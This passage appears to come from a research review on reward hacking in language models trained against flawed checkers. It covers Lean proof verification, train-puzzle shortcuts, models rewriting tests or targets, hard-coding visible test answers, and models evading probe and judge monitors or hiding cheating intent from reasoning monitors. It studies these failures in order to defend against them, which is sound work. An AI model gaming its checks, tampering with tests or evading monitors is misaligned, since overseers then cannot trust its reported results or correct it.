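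A strong prover can help find bad statements. If it proves the negation of a statement, the statement is false, and if it derives a contradiction from the hypotheses, the statement is vacuous. Rute recommends this method, which DeepSeek had used for its first prover. But the method can't detect a statement that is true and not vacuous but easier than the original problem. Finding such a statement requires comparing it with the original wording.

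### Comparing the proof with a trusted statement

SafeVerify, the tool that Tsoukalas used, takes two compiled files. One contains the trusted statement with a gap in place of its proof, and the other contains the submission. The tool runs the submission through the kernel and checks that it contains a theorem with the same name and compiled statement, proved using only the standard axioms.

The evidence for this approach is good but limited. GasStationManager, the pseudonymous developer of SafeVerify, adapted it to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it on DeepSeek's 439 published miniF2F solutions. SafeVerify rejected the known faulty proof and accepted 437 others. The remaining proof ran out of memory on the first machine but passed on a machine with more memory.

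Another user tested a different kind of cheating by redefining Lean's square-root notation above the theorem and then "proving" that √2 = 2. The theorem's source text looked the same as it would with the standard notation, but SafeVerify rejected it because the compiled statement no longer contained a square root.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a model with 560 billion parameters that can translate problems, write sketches and prove theorems. The team wrote a small parser that turns Lean code into a syntax tree, and a filter that compares the submission's tree with that of the original statement. The filter is meant to reject proofs that alter the theorem or its conditions, add axioms, or change the context in which Lean compiles them. The team used it when selecting training examples, during reinforcement learning, and when testing the model.

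The filter checks the source code, whereas SafeVerify compares Lean's compiled output. Comparing source code is probably quicker, but a filter of this kind has to recognise every harmful change to the code around the theorem. Redefining the square root, for example, leaves the text of the theorem unchanged. The filter might not have caught the 2025 proofs either, because they left the statement alone and added no axioms. However, the LongCat team was using Lean 4.15, which reports the gap.

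*LongCat-Flash-Prover* solved 97.1% of miniF2F-test with 72 attempts per problem, and 41.5% of PutnamBench with at most 220. These scores show that a model trained with strict filtering can perform well, but not how much cheating the filter prevented, because they aren't compared with scores for the same model trained without it.

The scores are also hard to compare with earlier ones. The team had a language model check whether the official benchmark statements matched the original problems, and replaced those that failed with translations written by the prover being tested. This may well have removed errors, but if a translation is wrong, Lean will still accept a valid proof of it.

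### Traps and second opinions

GasStationManager recommends using the safest available checker during training, even if it is slower, because repairing a model that has learned to exploit a fault would take more effort than running a slower checker. Rute proposes running a fast checker at each training step and the full set of checks periodically and on all published results. Neither tested how much the stricter checks would slow training.

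GasStationManager also suggests planting false statements among the training problems. If a model "proves" one, the checker must be faulty. A variant includes both a statement and its negation, since at most one of them should have a proof. Planted statements could in principle have exposed the 2025 fault, which allowed an apparent proof of a contradiction. But the fault turned up in only one of the 439 published solutions, so a few planted statements might not have been enough. Rute adds that a model may not seriously attempt a statement that is obviously false. And if the developers discard every model that "proves" a planted statement, they may select models that exploit faults only on other problems.

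Another idea is to have a language model read the proof without access to Lean. GasStationManager gave the faulty miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both pointed to the unfinished step. But both also rejected a correct proof, the one that had needed extra memory, because they couldn't follow its tactics. In another test, GasStationManager asked them to judge only the intermediate claims in the two proofs. Both approved every claim, including the one about averages, which is false as written because of the rounded exponent. The models had apparently recognised a famous inequality and overlooked the faulty division. These were informal trials on a handful of proofs, so they are weak evidence of how often such reviewers are wrong.

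### Will more checkers be enough?

Rute and GasStationManager disagree about whether better checking can keep up with stronger provers.

Rute thinks it largely can. If correctness depends only on a small amount of code that experts have inspected closely, a prover has very little to attack. Other programs could check the same proofs independently, developers could translate them into the logic of another proof assistant such as Coq or Metamath, and someone could formally verify the kernel. A prover would then need an ingenious exploit. On this view, the mistake in 2025 was to trust the front end, and common standards would prevent most repeats of it.

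GasStationManager expects an arms race, because training rewards a prover for breaking the checker, and if it succeeds, nothing alerts the developers. Some users will also want to accept proofs that rely on more than the kernel. For example, Lean has a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result without a full proof, and 11 of the published miniF2F solutions by another prover, Kimina-Prover, use it. SafeVerify rejects such proofs, although the one GasStationManager examined seemed to be a harmless count of a small set. People who want guarantees about programs they will run have to trust the compiler as well. Rute agreed that these worries were fair.

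Extra kernels would make it less likely that a bug in one of them goes unnoticed, because independently written programs rarely share bugs. But they would not have helped in 2025 unless each had to confirm that it had checked the theorem. Lean4checker reported no errors on a file that did not contain the theorem, and three more programs like it could have done the same. Extra kernels also would not help with a mistranslated statement, because they would all correctly accept its proof.

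Nobody in the discussion had measured how quickly provers get better at finding faults, so the disagreement remains unresolved. The fault was discovered in 2025 because DeepSeek had printed two of the proofs and a reader noticed that they proved almost nothing.

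## Training against checkers known to be incomplete

DeepSeek trained its prover against a faulty check by accident, but other researchers have trained models against flawed checks on purpose. They reward a model with a flawed check, keep a better check out of training, and count the outputs that pass the flawed check but fail the better one. Some models asked to find a general rule listed the answers instead, and some asked to solve an arithmetic puzzle rewrote the test. The checker's average error rate did not predict the damage well, because training moves the model towards whatever the checker wrongly accepts.

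### A list of labels instead of a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave language models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and properties of their cars, such as colour, and labels each train "eastbound" or "westbound". The model has to write a short logical rule that picks out the eastbound trains, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

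The same rule can be written in many ways, so a checker can't compare the answer with a reference answer. The basic check, called *extensional verification*, applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and compares the resulting labels with the correct ones. A model can pass this check by writing that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. Such a list contains no rule and can't classify a new train.

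The stricter check, *isomorphic verification*, gives every train and car a new name, keeps their properties and labels, and tests the same answer again. "Has a red car" still works, but the list fails because train 0 no longer exists. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a *shortcut* if it passes the basic check but fails after the renaming. The method needs only the model's answer, so it also works on models whose weights and reasoning are secret.

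The basic check handles the labels correctly, so the error is in the specification. The task in the prompt is to find a general pattern, but the formal condition covers only the trains in the puzzle.

The stricter check is incomplete too. A model could describe each eastbound train by all its properties and join the descriptions with "or". That would still be a list of answers, but it would pass the stricter check because renaming doesn't change the properties. Testing the answer on trains from outside the puzzle would catch many such lists.

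### Which models took the shortcut

Helff and colleagues collected one answer from each model to each of 1,000 puzzles across 20 levels of difficulty. Eight models with no publicly known RLVR training wrote no shortcuts. They included three Ministral models, GPT-4o and the chat version of GPT-5. The table shows some of the RLVR-trained models on the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column is calculated from the other two, so it is approximate.

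| Model | Solved under the stricter check | Shortcuts | Shortcuts as a share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 96% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | More than half |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0% |

With the basic check alone, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% on these puzzles, compared with 68% for GPT-5 mini at high effort and 50% for GPT-5. The stricter check reverses this order.

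More than 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles, and GPT-5 nano wrote nearly three-quarters of them. Across all 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini wrote no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that the extra computation may go into finding ways around the check. But GPT-5 mini also solved far more puzzles properly at high effort, so it may instead have tried for longer and listed the labels when it failed.

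Some of GPT-5's shortcuts looked like rules, but their conditions listed one particular car for each eastbound train. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that training may also favour hiding the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the prompt required a rule, so GPT-5 wrote its list in that form.

The comparison between models is weak evidence that RLVR causes shortcuts. Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models wrote no shortcuts even though they are known to have been trained with RLVR. One useful comparison is between Olmo 3 32B, which wrote no shortcuts, and Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more of the same kind of training and wrote 13.

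Helff and colleagues got better evidence from a training experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps each, one on the basic check and one on the stricter check, with everything else the same. In the copy trained on the basic check, the scores under both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the basic score kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points, with a maximum reward of 10. In the other copy, the gap stayed near zero.

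This shows that training against a flawed check can produce the shortcut in a model that didn't start with it. But there was only one run of each kind. Also, once the stricter check is the reward, its results can no longer be used to find what it misses. For example, a model that learned to list trains by their properties would also have shown a gap of zero.

### A puzzle with an editable test

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task in which the model can tamper with the checker. The model has to combine several given numbers with basic arithmetic, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It receives the puzzle in one file and the test in another, and it returns both files, so it can change the puzzle or the test as well as fill in the answer.

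There are two rewards, both 1 or 0:

- The *proxy reward* is 1 if the returned test passes on the returned puzzle.
- The *true reward* is 1 if the answer reaches the original target with the original numbers.

Khalifa and colleagues trained on the proxy reward plus a small reward for correct formatting. They recorded the true reward but never trained on it. They counted an attempt as a hack if the proxy reward was 1 and the true reward was 0.

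In one puzzle, the model had to combine the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 using arithmetic to reach 57. One trained model tried a few sums, got 175, and changed the target to 175. Another replaced the test with one that always passes. Neither found the solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10.

Changing the target replaces the specification with an easier one, as when a Dafny model deletes a postcondition. Replacing the test creates a checker error. Comparing the returned files with the originals would reveal either change, and making the test file read-only would prevent the model from replacing the test.

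### What 1% of bad examples did

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters directly by reinforcement learning. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the loophole. The other six got better at the puzzle even though they could have used the loophole too.

Developers often train a model to imitate a stronger model's answers before starting reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and, as is common, kept those that passed the test. About 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution.

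After imitating these answers, the six models still almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90%, while their true reward fell. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the puzzles when it always chose its most likely next word. But the hacking rate stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

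Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the resistant models had just seen too few bad examples. They trained three small models on sets of 2,000 answers, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three models started hacking earlier when the share of hacks was higher. Llama-3.2-3B now reached a hacking rate of about 80%, even with the 5% set. That set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the original data, so the share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number.

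The two Qwen models that Khalifa and colleagues examined in detail hacked in different ways. The 7B model, which had imitated o4-mini, almost always replaced the test. The 3B model, trained by reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the bad examples taught a particular method of cheating. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

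### Test suites as specifications

To see whether the habit carried over to other tasks, Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and on harder problems from LeetCode. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden.

A test suite is a specification that sets the output for a few inputs and allows any output for the others. In one HumanEval problem, the program has to find the largest divisor of n that is smaller than n. The visible tests used n = 3 and n = 7, and the answer is 1 for both. A trained model wrote a program that always returns 1, like the Dafny program that always returned 0. Another model wrote a program that hard-coded the expected answer to each visible test and returned 0 for every other input.

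Hidden tests catch both programs, but failing a hidden test doesn't prove that a model cheated. It may have made an honest attempt and missed a special case. Khalifa and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5 nano, decide whether each program exploited the visible tests. They compared its decisions with human labels and found moderate to substantial agreement. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the shares that it classed as hacks were:

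| Model | HumanEval, before any training | HumanEval, after all training | LeetCode, after all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | Not above 3% by much, if at all | 17% | 10% |

Qwen3-8B's rate was only 3% after imitating o4-mini, so its rise to 17% came during reinforcement learning on the arithmetic puzzle. The hacks in that puzzle changed the target or the test, so no model could have copied these tricks from it. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit rewards. However, the HumanEval prompt closely resembled the training prompt. Both supplied two files, asked for both back, and stated that only a passing test would earn a reward. The tendency may be weaker in tasks that look less like the training.

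Tests can also be wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, are broken. Training on a task wastes effort if its tests reject correct repairs, and can teach the model to write wrong repairs if the tests accept them.

### Why random errors do less harm

Suppose a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, and a policy answers correctly with probability p. Accepted correct answers then make up p(1 − b) of all answers, and accepted wrong ones make up (1 − p)a. The total acceptance rate is

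a + (1 − a − b)p

Suppose a checker makes random errors, accepting a wrong answer with probability a and rejecting a correct one with probability b. If a policy answers correctly with probability p, the checker accepts its answers at a rate of p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a. This rate rises with p whenever a + b is below 1, so the policy can raise its average reward only by getting more answers right. The errors reduce the average difference in reward between a correct answer and a wrong one from 1 to 1 − a − b. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.1, raising p from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the acceptance rate from 0.284 to 0.372.

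A shortcut that the checker always accepts scores 1. Not even a policy that solves every problem can match this, because the checker still rejects a tenth of its answers and it scores only 0.9. Suppose the policy uses the shortcut in some attempts and tries honestly in the rest:

| Attempts that use the shortcut | Accepted | Actually solved | Wrong answers that the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
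| 0.1% | 28.5% | 30% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 15% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Although the checker accepts only about 2% of wrong answers when measured before training, it can still reward the same shortcut repeatedly. With 256 attempts per training step, a shortcut that appears once in a thousand attempts turns up about every four steps and earns full reward each time.

Research on language models broadly supports this distinction. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied checkers that consistently misjudge answers with a certain property, and found that these errors can delay training, stall it or make it collapse, depending on their type. A review of this research, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), concludes that random errors mostly delay learning, while wrong acceptances that a policy can exploit lead to stalls or collapse. Consistent errors that the policy cannot trigger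 do limited or gradual damage.

*Checking the Checkers* notes, however, that random errors also lower the final result if the training budget is fixed and the algorithm penalises drift from the starting model. Cai and colleagues tested errors that depended on the format of the answer. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in unusual ones. For both kinds of format a + b is well below 1, yet a small Qwen model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. The formula gives the average reward, but it doesn't guarantee that a real training run will make progress.

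With Cai and colleagues' two corrections, the same model reached 31.2% and 31.9%. One correction subtracts a from each reward and divides by 1 − a − b. In the worked example, an accepted answer then counts as 1.11 and a rejected one as −0.02, so an honest policy's average reward is p again. But the shortcut also counts as 1.11 and still beats every honest policy, because correcting for the average error rate can't remove an error that the policy can trigger every time.

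Language models used as checkers are prone to accepting wrong answers. Cai and colleagues cite research in which these models accepted between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. In their own experiments, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on the verdicts of a small language model, and its average score fell from 12.6% to 8.7%. Training it on the verdicts of a rule-based checker instead raised the score to 15.9%, although rule-based checkers often reject correct answers because of how the answers are formatted.

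### Penalties and screening

If developers suspect that a check has loopholes, they can add a monitor that flags suspected hacks, then either subtract a *penalty* from the reward of each flagged answer or *screen* flagged answers from training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared the two on LeetCode problems with a small model, Qwen3-4B. An answer received a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests, but the model could replace the function that ran the tests. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds, which changed the order of the training problems. Without a monitor, hacking came to dominate in all ten runs.

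A hack earns 3.5, minus a penalty of 3 if the monitor flags it. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, with random errors, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns more, averaging 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, where the last term is the penalty for false alarms. If the monitor is right only 70% of the time, a hack earns 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65, so hacking earns more despite the penalty.

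With screening, if the monitor catches nine hacks out of ten, training ignores those nine, but the tenth still earns the full 3.5. Screening therefore weakens the push towards hacking without reversing it, whereas a large enough penalty can reverse it. But a penalty also gives the model a direct incentive to avoid being flagged, which it can do by hacking less or by hacking in ways that the monitor misses.

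Wong and colleagues tested two kinds of real monitor, a *probe* (a small network that reads the model's internal activations) and a larger language model acting as a judge. With a plain penalty, most runs still ended in hacking under either monitor. Artificial monitors that made random errors and were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. We would expect this from the acceptance formula, since a model can't learn to exploit errors that have no pattern.

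Stronger penalties reduced hacking but made evasion more likely. At the strongest setting, a double penalty that rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Screening with the probe stopped the model from changing its activations to evade the probe, but some runs still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Screening with the judge brought no benefit.

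Easier problems helped even without a monitor. When the model could solve 49% of the problems at the start, hacking took over in 60% of runs and began about 70 steps later on average than when it could solve 20%, where hacking took over in every run. This is probably because GRPO rewards each answer relative to the others in its group. A passing answer has an advantage of 2 if a fifth of the group passes but only 1 if half the group passes, so a hack gets half as much reinforcement.

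In the arithmetic puzzle, Khalifa and colleagues could detect every hack exactly, and penalties worked better. All the remedies they tried on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept hacking below 20%, but their effects on honest performance differed:

| Remedy | Effect on the true reward |
|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to touch the test | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction | Settled near 0.4 |
| Telling the model to hack during training, then removing the instruction | Fell early, then partly recovered |
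| Penalty for each hack | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing the hacks from the examples before imitation | Reached about 0.78, the best result |

Penalties also reduced hacking on other tasks, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. But cleaning the examples worked best, and it needs the resource-intensive exact check only once, on a fixed set of answers.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes a way to reduce reward hacking without a monitor. The method penalises changes in the model's word-by-word predictions on the prompt, but not in its answers. On three tasks, it kept hacking below 3%, while ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.

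### How models got past the monitor

Wong and colleagues found that the model evaded the probe in two stages. It first learned hacks whose text the probe would have misjudged anyway. Later, once hacking was common, the model's activations also shifted, so the probe gave the same text a lower score than it would have given with the original model's activations. The model never had direct access to the probe's workings, so the penalties alone were enough to cause this.

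With the judge, hacks included more material that made them look legitimate. Explanations after the code appeared in 29% of hacks and printed test cases with labels in 21%, compared with 5% for each without the judge. Each feature alone correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so these features probably explain only part of the evasion.

Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones lost less of it during training. Models trained with the strongest judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with the weakest. Letting the judges reason before answering helped one and made another worse.

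A monitor can also read the model's written reasoning, which may state a plan to cheat. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised such statements in an OpenAI reasoning model that could edit both its code and the tests. According to Khalifa and colleagues, the model at first cheated openly, for example by rewriting grading scripts. Under more training pressure, its reasoning no longer revealed its intent, but it kept cheating at high rates. Penalising visible intent can thus remove the evidence of cheating without stopping the cheating. Wong and colleagues' model wrote no reasoning before its answers, so their results don't address this problem.

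### Measuring the gap

Evaluating this kind of training requires a stricter check that isn't used in the reward or to choose which model to keep. It should also be a different kind of check from the one used in training. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, one judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. A second language model used as the check would therefore have missed many of the same hacks. The results of running the original tests or renaming the trains don't depend on how convincing an answer looks.

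The most informative figure is the share of accepted outputs that fail the hidden check. On the hardest train puzzles, Olmo 3.1 32B wrote only 7 shortcuts in 250 answers, but they made up more than half of the answers that passed the visible check. Counting hacks as a share of all answers can also give a misleadingly low figure for a weak model, since a model that never passes the visible check has no successful hacks to count.

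Several random seeds are necessary because hacking often takes over in some runs but not others. If a method fails in one run out of five, three runs will show no failures about half the time, and ten runs about 11% of the time. The seeds should also be new. Wong and colleagues built a probe from the outputs of three training runs. When they repeated training with the same three seeds, the model's activations didn't shift to evade the probe, but with seven new seeds they shifted substantially.

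Finally, someone has to read a random sample of accepted outputs, because a hidden check catches only the failures its designer thought of. This is how Tan found the program that returned 0, which had passed every automatic check. The sample has to be fairly large. If 1.2% of accepted answers are hacks, as in o4-mini's examples, someone who reads 50 random answers has a 45% chance of seeing at least one, and would have to read about 250 for a 95% chance.
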